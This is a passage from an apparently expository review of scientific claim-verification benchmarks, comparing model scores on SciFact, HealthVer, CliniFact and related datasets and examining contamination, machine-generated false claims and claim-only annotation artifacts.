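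On the 91 test claims, the full system was right 86.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 with the abstract alone 82.2 percent, a difference of about four claims. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the full text. SCitance's labels describe what the abstract shows, so if the full paper settles a claim that the abstract leaves open, the better verdict counts as an error. The second stage can therefore raise accuracy only on claims where GPT-5.4 wrongly judged the abstract insufficient. GPT-4 is given the abstract again along with the passages, so some of the gain may come from having a second model read it. Having GPT-4 recheck the abstract without the full text would separate the two effects.

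In the same experiments, the models did worse when they could also answer "not enough information". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 93.2 percent of the claims when it had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", but on only 81.1 percent with the third label included. GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8 to 74.4 percent. Any extra option makes a test harder, but this one is also harder to judge from memory. A model that knows the field can often choose between "supported" and "refuted" without reading the abstract, but it has to read the abstract, or remember it in detail, to know that it leaves the question open.

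### The strongest models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a SciFact score for the strongest models of 2026. The nearest results are from SciClaimEval, a competition in which the evidence is a table or figure from a paper. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence, which supports the claim, and once with a slightly altered copy meant to refute it. In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on both parts of the competition and a twelfth on the first part only.

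Claude Fable 5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 86.3 on the development set, compared with 84.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a stricter measure, which counts a pair as correct only if the model labels both versions correctly, Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4 percent. The claim is worded identically in both versions, so a model that judged only the wording would give both the same label and get no pairs right. When the researchers showed Claude Fable 5 both versions together and asked which one supported the claim, it was right 97.7 percent of the time, so comparing two pieces of evidence is evidently much easier than judging one alone.

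If someone did publish a SciFact score for these models, it might not distinguish them well from older ones. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Library of Medicine, tested models on five biomedical datasets, including SciFact and HealthVer. Large models from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-5 all averaged between 71.7 and 73.6 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained two models of only 3 billion parameters on 1.5 million machine-made examples, and these scored 72.8 and 73.2 percent. The tests themselves may partly explain why models of such different sizes score so similarly. Jin and colleagues point to ambiguous claims and doubtful labels, though they also found that the models made real mistakes in knowledge and reasoning.

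### Which scores can be compared

Two earlier studies tested verifiers on data other than SciFact. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Claim Verification with Fine-Tuned NLI Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on SciFact and then tested it on HealthVer. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, introduced CliniFact and tested a range of models on it. The table gives their results beside the newer ones.

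| Study | Model | Claims | Was the abstract supplied? | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B (zero-shot) | SciFact and CliniFact mixed | Five sentences | Macro-F1 | 79.4, 72.0, 63.9 |
| Kumar | GPT-4o, GPT-5 (zero-shot) | SciFact | Marked sentences, or nothing | Macro-F1 | 85.6, 77.9 |
| Kumar | Mistral-7B (fine-tuned) | SciFact | Marked sentences, or nothing | Macro-F1 | 88.4 |
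| Košprdić and colleagues | DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | SciFact | Yes, with the title | F1 | 88 |
| Košprdić and colleagues | GPT-4 (zero-shot) | SciFact | Yes, with the title | F1 | About 81 |
| Košprdić and colleagues | DeBERTa (fine-tuned on SciFact) | HealthVer | HealthVer's own evidence texts | F1 | 48 |
| Kumar | GPT-4o, GPT-5 (zero-shot) | HealthVer | HealthVer's own evidence texts | Macro-F1 | 53.2, 42.4 |
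| Zhang and colleagues | BioBERT, Llama3-70B (both fine-tuned) | CliniFact | Yes, with the title | Accuracy | 80.2, 53.6 |
| *DeepSciVerify* | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 (zero-shot) | SCitance | Yes | Micro-F1 | 82.2, 81.1, 74.4 |
| *DeepSciVerify* | Full two-stage system | SCitance | Yes, then full text if needed | Micro-F1 | 86.7 |
| Bao and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol (zero-shot) | SciClaimEval | No, a table or figure | Macro-F1 | 86.3, 84.5 |
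| Jin and colleagues | Large models up to GPT-5 (zero-shot) | Five datasets | Yes | Average accuracy | 71.7 to 73.6 |

Scores are comparable when they come from the same study and the same claims. DeBERTa's 7-point lead over GPT-4 meets that standard, but the test set was a tenth of 1,213 claim-abstract pairs, so the lead amounts to only eight or nine pairs. The two scores of 88 in the SciFact rows are not comparable, because DeBERTa had to judge whether an abstract settled the claim, while Mistral-7B only had to detect an empty field.

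These scores can't be compared with the 72.5 that MultiVerS reached on SciFact's test set, because MultiVerS had to search more than 5,000 abstracts for evidence, whereas the models in the table were given preselected evidence.

The metrics differ too. Micro-F1 is the same as accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label, so common labels count for more. In the laptop experiment, Llama had slightly higher accuracy than Qwen3 (81.1 percent against 80.8), but its macro-F1 was more than 7 points lower because it missed so many refuted claims. Qwen3 is the better choice for a reader who mainly wants to catch false claims.

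### From SciFact to HealthVer

A fall from 88 to 48 suggests that the model never learned to verify claims. Kumar saw similar falls in four models that he fine-tuned on SciFact, which scored between 86 and 89 there and between 31 and 45 on HealthVer. He attributes the falls to the empty fields in SciFact, which the models could not rely on in HealthVer because it supplies text for every claim. BioLinkBERT, one of the four, had a perfect F1 for "not enough information" on SciFact and 0.3 on HealthVer.

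The trick can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa couldn't use it. Košprdić and colleagues gave DeBERTa a title and abstract for every claim, including the undecided ones, and it still lost 40 points. Kumar also argues that models trained on HealthVer transfer well to SciFact. His Mistral-7B did, scoring 65.2 on HealthVer and 69.3 on SciFact, but his Qwen2.5-3B fell from 53.6 to 37.9.

Another explanation is that the boundaries between labels differ in the two datasets. SciFact's makers removed partially supported claims, while HealthVer contains claims with several parts. Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a claim from another dataset, MedAESQA. The claim lists four treatments as effective against post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source discusses only two of them. The dataset's label is "not enough information". Their model answered "partial agreement", which they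 count as support when computing accuracy. They judged such answers acceptable, and a careful person might give either answer.

BioLinkBERT's scores are consistent with this explanation. On HealthVer it scored 31.5 after training on SciFact, 62.4 after training on 1,008 HealthVer examples and 81.9 after training on all 10,590. HealthVer's labels must therefore follow some regular pattern that a model can learn from HealthVer examples but not from SciFact. That pattern could be a different standard of support or include verbal clues unrelated to the evidence.

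GPT-5's HealthVer score also seems to reflect a difference in standards. It recognized only 8.8 percent of the claims that HealthVer's annotators considered supported. It can clearly read biomedical text, since it performs so well on SciFact's refuted claims, so it probably required stronger evidence than the annotators did.

Some differences come from the models rather than the label definitions, though. Qwen3 and Mistral received the same sentences, prompt and label definitions, but one found 80 percent of the refuted claims and the other found 27 percent.

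### What CliniFact's scores measure

Zhang and colleagues created CliniFact's claims automatically, by filling a template with entries from a registry of clinical trials. One claim is, in shortened form, that the drug cilostazol is non-inferior or equivalent to aspirin in terms of the number of patients with a first stroke. ("Non-inferior" means not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.)

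The labels also came from the registry. If the paper reported the trial's results, the label was "evidence" when the trial's p-value was below 0.05 and "inconclusive" when it was 0.05 or higher. If the registry listed the paper only as background reading, the label was "not enough information".

None of CliniFact's labels means "refuted". In one trial, patients reported an average pain score of 2.9 after a nerve block and 3.0 after injections around the joint. CliniFact labels the claim that the nerve block is superior "inconclusive". An annotator following SciFact's guide might well have chosen "refuted", since the abstract says that pain did not differ between the groups. A model that had learned one dataset's labeling convention would make errors on the other dataset.

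Reviewers corrected the test labels by hand, agreeing with the automatic ones 80 percent of the time, but did not correct the training labels. If the training labels are about as reliable, about a fifth of the examples used to fine-tune the models were mislabeled.

BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, reached 80.2 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, while the far larger Llama3-70B reached 53.6 percent with fine-tuning and 34.3 percent without it. But 227 of the 394 test claims are labelled "not enough information", so a system that always gave that answer would score 57.6 percent, more than Llama3-70B scored even with fine-tuning. The medical model Meditron-70B scored 28.7 percent with a macro-F1 of 14.9, exactly what a system would score by answering "evidence" to every claim.

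Such scores suggest a problem with how the models gave their answers rather than how well they read. In the zero-shot tests, Zhang and colleagues took as the answer whichever of three words (TRUE, FALSE or NONE) the model assigned the highest probability, and Llama3-8B scored 32.0 percent. Narayanan and colleagues instead used a detailed prompt and had models write out a verdict. Their three models, which were about the same size and also not trained on CliniFact, were right on 79 to 84 percent of its claims.

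The second group had removed the "inconclusive" claims, which made the task easier, but this can't account for the difference. Even if Llama3-8B got every inconclusive claim in the test set wrong, it would have been right on 126 of the remaining 340, or 37 percent. The two experiments also used different versions of Llama and different amounts of text, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the comparison undermines the conclusion that large general models can't verify clinical claims.

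### Half a million abstracts

In all these experiments the model received evidence that somebody had already found. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) had already tested, in *SCIFACT-OPEN*, what happens when the evidence must be found first. They took 279 claims from SciFact's test set and replaced the collection of about 5,000 abstracts with one of 500,000, chosen mostly at random from biomedical papers and not limited to prestigious journals.

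Nobody could read half a million abstracts for each claim, so the researchers used pooling, a method search engine developers have long used. For each claim, a search system retrieved the 50 most promising abstracts. Four verification systems then judged them, and the researchers collected each system's 250 most confident verdicts. Because some of these verdicts covered the same abstracts, the pool contained 732 claim-abstract pairs instead of 1,000. Human annotators labeled them all and found evidence in 251, about a third. Pairs in neither the pool nor the original SciFact labels counted as "not enough information".

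Every system did much worse than on the original collection, losing at least 16 points of F1. MultiVerS fell from 72.5 to 52.4. VerT5erini fell from 68.2 to 36.4, because only a quarter of the abstracts it returned were correct. The systems mostly erred by accepting abstracts that contained no evidence or missing ones that did, and they rarely confused support with refutation. Their main weakness was again in recognizing whether an abstract settles a claim.

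Pooling also favors the systems that contribute to the pool. A new system may find evidence that no annotator has seen, and its correct answer then counts as a mistake. To measure this, Wadden and colleagues rescored each of the four systems as if the others had built the pool without it. Three of them lost about 15 percent of their F1. A 2026 model would face the same disadvantage unless annotators checked the new evidence it found.

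### A claim about teaching hospitals

In the larger collection, annotators examined 206 claim-abstract pairs and found that the evidence didn't quite match the claim in 91 of them, or 44 percent. In 53 of those, the evidence was about something narrower than the claim.

One claim is "Teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals." An abstract reports that women with gynecological cancer may survive longer if treated at teaching centers or regional cancer centers than at community or general hospitals. This evidence is narrower than the claim because it covers only one group of diseases and one measure of care. The finding is also tentative, and it groups teaching centers with regional cancer centers.

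The label is nevertheless "supported". The annotators followed four rules that the makers of FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset, had set out:

| The abstract | Label for the claim |
|---|---|
| Supports a special case of it | Supported |
| Refutes a special case of it | Not enough information |
| Supports a more general statement | Not enough information |
| Refutes a more general statement | Refuted |

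If the abstract had instead reported that women with these cancers survived for a shorter time at teaching centers, it would refute a special case of the claim, and the label would be "not enough information". A finding about gynecological cancer can therefore support the broad claim but not refute it. This is backward if "teaching hospitals provide better care" means better care for every disease, because one counterexample would refute that claim and one favorable example would not prove it. The rules make sense only if the claim means that teaching hospitals are better in at least some respect.

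A second abstract in the collection, which considers hospitals more broadly, concludes that teaching status alone doesn't appear to make outcomes markedly better or worse. The annotators labeled the claim "refuted" for this abstract. A system has to give both verdicts to get full credit, so one that judges the claim only by its plausibility will get one wrong. In SciFact-Open, 16 of the 81 claims with evidence from at least two abstracts have both supporting and refuting evidence.

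The researchers suggest that a system should also rewrite the claim to fit what each abstract shows. For the first abstract, the rewritten claim would be "Teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care than non-teaching hospitals." This would be more useful to a patient than the word "supported" and would remove most of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

### Reading or remembering

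Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test, which can raise the model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a commonsense test, describes a scale of severity from general information about a test to its actual items and labels.

SciFact is vulnerable to the most severe kind of contamination. Anyone has been able to download its training and development claims with their labels since 2020. Because the test labels are private, researchers tend to test new models on the public claims. Kumar tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the development claims, Košprdić and colleagues took their test set from the public claims, and the laptop experiment used the training claims. The private labels may also be exposed, because SciFact-Open, released in 2022, reuses 279 of the 300 test claims with their original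 evidence.

No one knows how much memorized labels raise SciFact scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 items from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and found signs of contamination in 13.8 percent. He estimated that this added about 3 to 5 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the subject. The estimate doesn't apply to SciFact, which is a different kind of test and probably has fewer copies online. Memorized labels can't have helped the smallest models much, at least, because Mistral 7B missed most of the refuted claims it was tested on, and those claims all came from SciFact's public training set.

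Even a model that was not trained on SciFact could have learned its answers elsewhere, because the source papers are well cited and other papers repeat their findings. Keeping the labels private does not prevent this.

The usual checks for overlap don't rule out recall either. Jin and colleagues found that 8 percent of the source articles in their tests also appeared in the training data they had made. When they left out the affected test items, average accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point. That is good evidence that their own training data didn't inflate the scores. But they had started from existing Llama and Qwen models, and the check doesn't cover the data used to train those models. To distinguish recall from use of the evidence provided, researchers have to change or remove that evidence and test the model again.

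Answers can leak through a test's files or software as well as through a model's training. In the development file for SciClaimEval, the supporting version of each pair comes first. Bao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the two versions in cases where their other models were undecided. It was right 97 percent of the time when the supporting version came first and 82 percent when it came second, so a test that kept the file's order would have overstated its ability. Separately, their own software mistakenly used hidden information about the pairs, which raised Claude Fable 5's score from 74.4 percent to an implausible 99.4 percent before they corrected it.

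## False claims written by machine, and what the wording gives away

An expert wrote SciFact's negations by hand, which is slow and expensive. Later test-makers have mostly used software to alter true claims, and people usually check only a sample of them. Some of the altered claims are not false. The software can also leave patterns in the wording that reveal whether a claim is labelled true or false.

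### Three ways to alter a claim

The claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies" shows how the methods differ. The altered versions below illustrate the steps and are not outputs of the software.

The simplest way to make a false claim is to replace one word in a true one. *COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) used this method to build a dataset of 4,086 claims about COVID-19. Its true claims are titles of posts from a Reddit forum whose moderators require a source for every post. To alter a claim, the software first picks out the words that matter most to its meaning, using BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on SciFact. These are the words the model gives the most weight when it labels the claim. In the rapamycin claim, "slows" would probably be one of them. The software hides the word, and a second model, trained on coronavirus papers, suggests replacements,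 perhaps including "delays" and "accelerates". A third model scores how strongly each new sentence contradicts the original, from 0 to 1, and the software keeps up to three that score above 0.9. "Delays" should fail and "accelerates" should pass, which gives "Rapamycin accelerates aging in fruit flies."

Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, drew their replacements from UMLS, a very large catalog of medical concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Their method has five steps:

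1. Software finds the medical terms in the claim and matches each one to a concept in UMLS.
2. For each concept, it collects the siblings, which are neighboring concepts in the hierarchy, and keeps those of the same type. If the concept is a drug, the siblings must be drugs too.
3. It ranks the siblings by similarity and keeps the closest 20. To measure similarity, it represents each concept as a list of numbers that reflects how medical documents use it. For rapamycin, a likely candidate is tacrolimus, another drug that suppresses the immune system.
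4. It puts each sibling into the claim under all its names. GPT-2, an early language model, measures the perplexity of every version, and only the most natural-sounding version for each sibling remains.
5. From these, it chooses the sentence that most strongly contradicts the original, according to a model trained to recognize contradictions.

The result might be "Tacrolimus slows aging in fruit flies." UMLS also contains some verbs, so the method can instead reverse the direction of an effect. In a claim about cell signaling, it changed "prevents" to "accelerates".

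Alvarez, Bennett and Wang (2024), in *Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text*, used GPT-3.5 to write the false claims. Their dataset, SCitance, uses the original citation sentences from which SciFact's writers had made their claims. These sentences often have several clauses, so changing one word may not be enough to negate them. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to negate each sentence while changing as few words as possible. They kept a negation only if its length was within 10 percent of the original's and GPT-4 agreed that the two sentences were opposites. For the rapamycin claim, the result might be "Rapamycin fails to slow aging in fruit flies."

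GPT-3.5 was used to write the false claims because GPT-4, though stronger, tended to insert "not". For example, given a sentence stating that about 90 percent of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months, GPT-4 wrote that 90 percent "do not occur" before that age, while GPT-3.5 changed 90 percent to 10 percent. Read literally, the two versions mean the same thing, but the "not" in GPT-4's version is a clue that the claim is false.

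The three altered rapamycin claims are false in different ways, and the abstract by Bjedov and colleagues, which reports that the drug lengthens flies' lives, doesn't refute all of them:

| Change | Altered claim | Correct label, given that abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Direction reversed | Rapamycin accelerates aging in fruit flies | Refuted |
| Relation negated | Rapamycin fails to slow aging in fruit flies | Refuted |
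| Entity swapped | Tacrolimus slows aging in fruit flies | Not enough information |

Reversing a claim differs from negating it. If rapamycin had no effect on aging, "slows" and "accelerates" would both be false, and only "fails to slow" would be true. Replacing rapamycin with tacrolimus creates a more serious problem, because an abstract about rapamycin can't show whether a claim about tacrolimus is true. Wright and colleagues nevertheless paired each altered claim with the original abstract and labeled the claim "refuted".

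### How many of the false claims are false

Wright and colleagues tested three methods of altering claims: their own, their version of the COVID-Fact method, and a baseline that replaces an entity with a random one of the same type. Annotators compared 100 altered claims from each method with the originals. They assumed that the original claim was true and judged what that implied about the altered one.

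| Method | Definitely false | Might be true | Definitely true | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random entity | 1 | 81 | 1 | 17 |
| Word replacement | 10 | 64 | 9 | 17 |
| Knowledge base | 15 | 75 | 3 | 7 |

The knowledge-base method produced the most readable claims and the most real contradictions, but only 15 in 100 were definitely false. Most were like the tacrolimus claim. They sound plausible, as test claims should, but "refuted" is probably the wrong label for them. The comparison is also a little unfair to COVID-Fact, because Wright and colleagues used a statistical keyword finder to choose which words to replace. Saakyan and colleagues had tried that method and found that it picked out 54 percent of the words that people would have changed, while BERT picked out 68 percent.

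Saakyan and colleagues reported a much better result for their own claims, counting 76 percent of the sentences that scored above 0.9 as real contradictions. But they had asked crowd workers whether the original claim implied the new one, and expected them to answer "not implied" when a noun had changed. This test apparently counted many claims as contradictions that Wright's annotators would have put under "might be true". One of COVID-Fact's false claims changes "FDA takes key action" to "WHO takes key action", but both agencies could have acted. Another changes "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions". The researchers present this as a reversal, but a reaction can be both rare and systemic.

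The remedy is to check each altered claim against the evidence as well as the original claim. In *ClimateViz* (2025), a dataset of claims about climate charts, software alters claims by reversing a trend or swapping one measured quantity for another, and a model discards weak contradictions. Two experts then confirm that the chart refutes each remaining claim. This review brings back much of the work that automation was meant to avoid.

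### Training verifiers on machine-made claims

Researchers can also check a set of machine-made claims by training a verifier on it and testing the verifier on claims that people wrote. Wright and colleagues generated true claims from citation sentences, altered some of them with the knowledge-base method and trained a verifier on the results. On SciFact's development set, with abstracts supplied, the verifier reached a macro-F1 of 70.9. The same model trained on SciFact's own claims reached 77.7. The researchers report that machine-made claims give about 90 percent of that performance without any expert labels.

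The benefit of the generated claims is smaller than this suggests. A verifier trained only on Wikipedia claims scored 67.8 after the researchers adjusted how readily it answered "not enough information", so the generated claims added about three points. The score is also a poor measure of the claims' quality. Wright and colleagues generated true claims in two ways, and annotators judged 44 percent of the claims acceptable from one method and 12 percent from the other. Verifiers trained on the two sets scored 70.9 and 71.1, although the set with worse claims was more than five times as large.

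A model trained on COVID-Fact correctly labeled 80.8 percent of SciFact's supported and refuted claims, nearly as many as the 83.7 percent for a model trained on SciFact itself. The SciFact-trained model correctly labeled only 56.9 percent of COVID-Fact's claims, fewer than it would have by always answering "refuted". Saakyan and colleagues think this is because COVID-Fact mixes scientific claims with everyday ones. The doubtful labels may matter too, since learning from SciFact's contradictions gives a model no basis for rejecting the claim about the WHO.

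SCitance's negations also worked as examples in a prompt. On SciFact's test set, Alvarez and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 68.6 without examples, 71.7 with examples from SCitance and 72.2 with examples from SciFact. With only 300 claims in the test set, the difference between the last two scores is too small to be meaningful.

A high score on a dataset's own test items is weak evidence that a model can tell true scientific claims from false ones. *SciClaimHunt* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains about 109,000 pairs of claims and papers. To create unsupported pairs, the researchers had a Llama model write opposites of true claims, changed numbers, swapped entities, and paired true claims with unrelated papers. A BERT model trained on the dataset was right on 98.5 percent of its test items but on only 72.8 percent of SciFact's, where always answering "supported" would give 64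 percent.

Differences in subject and length of evidence may explain part of this drop, but some of the false claims were also too easy to detect. A system can recognize an unrelated paper by its vocabulary, and such a paper doesn't refute the claim. Some of the opposites are absurd. In one, a language model called AdaBERT "achieves inferior performance" while running 12.7 to 29.3 times slower. Scientists seldom publish a method that performs worse and runs slower, so a reader could reject this claim without opening the paper. Still, the model that transferred best, which represents the whole paper as a network of related sentences, reached 82.3 percent on SciFact.

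### Newer methods

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 still use a language model to edit true claims, but with more specific instructions. ChatGPT wrote the false claims for *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) by reversing the meaning of true ones with as few edits as possible, because claims written from scratch might have telltale wording. The instructions in *M2-Verify* (2026), a dataset whose evidence includes images, list the permitted changes and forbid simple negation with "not", "no" or "without".

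*ScienceJudge* (2026) bases its edits on errors that have already occurred. GPT-5.5 examines sentences that the evidence does not support and describes each error as a pattern with three parts: the part of the sentence that is wrong, the edit that would produce the error, and when that edit makes sense. One pattern changes which figure or table a sentence cites but not the finding. The false claims should therefore resemble real mistakes more closely than reversed findings do.

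In the training data for Med-V1, the pair of small verifiers from the US National Library of Medicine, claims are labeled after they are written. For each of a million articles, GPT-4o-mini wrote one claim that the article should support and one that it should refute. Search software then matched every claim with other relevant articles, and three language models voted on the label for each claim-article pair. One claim, written to agree with its source, was that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants more than a rival drug does. Another article reported less bleeding with the rival, so that pair got the label "strong contradiction". SciFact has hardly any pairs of this kind.

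Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training label 100 of these pairs and then agree on an answer. On a three-way scale, the models' label matched the agreed answer 87 times, while the individual annotators matched it 73, 75 and 78 times. The sample included only pairs on which the models had agreed, so it may be easier than average. Training on this data raised the two verifiers' average accuracy by about 22 points.

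### Guessing the label from the claim

The claim-only test comes from research on natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a widely used dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) argues that the instructions led them into habits that left patterns called annotation artifacts. For example, a worker who needed a sentence that might or might not be true, given a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, added a motive by writing that she was helping to provide for her family. A simple classifier given only the second sentences labeled far more of them correctly than it would have by always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found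 the same weakness in most of the ten datasets it examined.

The wording of machine-written sentences can also give away their labels. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes classifiers trained on the second sentences in SNLI. A version of BERT correctly labeled 72 percent of new sentences written by people and 88 percent of those written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's wording gave away more than the crowd workers' did. For instance, GPT-4 often began with "There" when writing a sentence that followed from the first.

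A RoBERTa-large model trained only on the claims in COVID-Fact reached 67.5 percent accuracy and an F1 of 40, and Saakyan and colleagues conclude that the wording doesn't give away the label. But 274 of the 404 test claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would give 67.8 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 40.4. The model evidently did little else. There may have been nothing to learn from the wording, or training may have failed and left the model choosing the more common label. The second possibility is worth checking, because COVID-Fact contains odd wording, such as a claim in which "mice in UK" take the place of people.

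### The disagreement over SciFact

Wadden and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa-large on SciFact's claims alone, without the evidence. They took its 44.5 percent accuracy as a sign that the negations had not introduced "severe artifacts". Two years later, Wright and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on SciFact, trained a model on the same claims alone. It performed well above both random guessing and a baseline that always gives the most common label, and they concluded that SciFact probably contains some artifacts.

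Much of the disagreement may come from the metric. Wadden and colleagues reported accuracy, while Wright and colleagues probably reported macro-F1, as they did in their main experiments. Both teams tested on SciFact's development set (124 supported claims, 112 with not enough information and 64 refuted). These counts are enough to calculate how the two baselines would score on each metric, and how a model would score if it got 44.5 percent of the claims with each label right and divided its errors evenly.

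| Strategy | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 41.3 | 19.5 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Right on 44.5 percent of each label | 44.5 | 43.7 |

The imaginary model in the bottom row beats the majority baseline by 3 points on accuracy and by 24 on macro-F1. The baseline's macro-F1 is low because it never predicts two of the three labels, so its F1 on both is zero. The two teams could therefore have observed nearly the same behavior and described it differently. With 300 claims, chance alone could produce an accuracy lead of about 3 points.

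The third label also makes accuracy a poor measure of how much the wording gives away. SciFact's "not enough information" claims come from the same kind of citation sentences as its supported ones, so their wording should look much the same. A model that recognized every refuted claim from its wording, but couldn't distinguish the other two kinds and called them all "supported", would be right on 64 + 124 = 188 of the 300 claims, or 62.7 percent. That is only about 21 points above the majority baseline. The 3 points that Wadden and colleagues found are still a small part of that, about a seventh.

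The models may also have differed, and different models can pick up different clues. Wright and colleagues used LongChecker, an early version of MultiVerS, in their main experiments. The two conclusions are compatible if SciFact's wording contains modest clues but no severe ones. Settling the question would require running both models on only the supported and refuted claims and reporting both metrics.

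Wright and colleagues also trained a claim-only model on their machine-made claims. It performed close to chance on SciFact's development set, which they took to mean that the generated claims have fewer artifacts. But the experiment shows only that what the model learned from the generated claims doesn't help with SciFact's. The generated claims could have artifacts of their own, such as unusual drug names, that SciFact's negations lack. Testing the model on other generated claims would reveal such artifacts. Wright and colleagues mention that differences between the two sets of claims may have contributed to the result.

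### Traces or knowledge

A model can guess a label from the claim alone for two reasons. Suppose it labels "Rapamycin speeds up aging in fruit flies" as refuted without seeing an abstract. It may have learned from SciFact's training claims that phrases like "speeds up" are more common in negations, which would be an artifact of how the dataset was written. Or it may have learned from biology papers that rapamycin lengthens flies' lives. The claim-only test can't distinguish these two explanations, because both lead to the same verdict. Wright and colleagues note in a footnote that even if a dataset had no artifacts, a claim-only model should beat random guessing, because its earlier training probably covered the subject.

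A classifier that only counts words can help separate stored knowledge from clues in the wording. It has no stored knowledge, so anything it scores above the baseline must come from patterns in the dataset. In the study of machine-written sentences, such a classifier labeled 64 percent of SNLI's sentences correctly, 8 percentage points fewer than BERT. BERT also takes word order into account and can find subtler clues, so this gap doesn't measure its knowledge.

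The opposite approach uses a model that knows a lot but wasn't trained on the dataset. Alvarez and colleagues had GPT-4 judge SCitance's 74 supported and refuted test sentences without abstracts. It scored 69.7, and they concluded from this "low" score that the negations had no significant bias that a model could exploit. But always answering "refuted" would score 52.7, and GPT-4 scored 88.1 with the abstracts, so it gained about half of its lead over a constant answer without seeing any evidence.

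GPT-4 couldn't have learned SCitance's patterns by fine-tuning, so stored knowledge is the more likely cause, but a good language model may also detect that a sentence has been altered. Alvarez and colleagues looked for signs of alteration by comparing the perplexity of the originals and the negations, and found no significant difference (p = 0.468). However, they compared the two groups as wholes. Comparing each negation with its own original would have been a more sensitive test, because perplexity varies greatly between sentences for reasons unrelated to negation.

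*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) scores how well models separate true claims from false ones without evidence, using nine datasets of mostly general claims. When asked directly, the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 and GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0. With evidence from a search, Phi-4-mini still averaged only 76.5. Both models were given the same wording, so the gap probably reflects GPT-4.1's greater knowledge, unless it is also much better at detecting traces in the wording.

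A more direct experiment would replace "rapamycin" with an invented drug name in both the original claim and its negation. Knowledge of the drug would then be useless, but a telltale phrase like "speeds up" would remain. The experiment still wouldn't remove a general expectation that papers report drugs that work.

The distinction matters most to people who build datasets. They can reduce traces by rewriting claims, but they can't remove what a model learned in training, and newer models have learned more. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) reports that language models could judge many health claims without evidence. Its test included true claims from COVID-Fact, the dataset on which RoBERTa-large had learned nothing from the wording. A low claim-only score therefore applies only to the model that produced it, and RoBERTa-large's 44.5 percent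 on SciFact in 2020 doesn't show how well a current model could score from the claims alone.

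## Claims whose main point is right and whose detail is wrong

Most of the false claims described so far get the main point wrong by reversing an effect, changing a number or naming the wrong drug. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied false claims that get the main point right but a detail wrong, such as which patients could join a trial. All eight commercial models they tested accepted more of these than of ordinary false claims, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was small.

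### Checking every part or only the main one

A claim usually asserts several things at once. Take the claim that a breast cancer trial is open to women with tumors larger than 2 centimeters, whatever their ethnic background. The main point is about who has the right kind of tumor, and the words about background are a detail. Liu and colleagues contrast two ways of checking such a claim:

- **Full check:** accept the claim if, for every part cᵢ, some set of evidence Sᵢ establishes cᵢ. Otherwise reject it.
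- **Shortcut:** accept the claim if a single piece of evidence e establishes c*, the most prominent part. Otherwise reject it.

Liu and colleagues call the first procedure closed-world verification, because it treats anything the evidence doesn't establish as false, and the second salient-constraint checking. The most prominent part of a claim is the one the evidence addresses most directly, without any need to combine facts. They don't measure prominence, so which part counts as the main one is a matter of judgment. They also use only two verdicts, and "reject" covers both "refuted" and "not enough information" in SciFact's labels.

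For a claim with one main point and one detail, the procedures compare as follows:

| Main point | Detail | Full check | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Accept | Accept |
| Contradicted | Supported | Reject | Reject |
| Supported | Contradicted | Reject | Accept (wrong) |

If all the false claims in a test belong to the second row, the two procedures label every claim the same way, so a model could get a perfect score without checking any details. The procedures can differ only on claims of the third kind, which Liu and colleagues call compositionally infeasible.

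This argument fits SciFact fairly well, because each SciFact claim states a single finding. But some of the false claims in the three other datasets Liu and colleagues used depend on details or on several facts together. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined 60 of the refuted claims in *SCITAB* and found that 10 percent were partially right. In *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked an average of nearly eight relevant facts per statement. If the ordinary false claims already include some of the harder kind, the measured difference between the two kinds will be smaller than the real one.

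### Corrupting a combination of facts

To make the new claims, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini start from a true claim and its source, and build a false claim in five steps:

1. List five facts that a reader could find directly in the source.
2. Write three true statements that each combine at least two of the facts.
3. Write three true conclusions that each draw on at least two of the combinations.
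4. Corrupt one combination or conclusion, for example by widening the group it applies to, and leave the five facts as they are.
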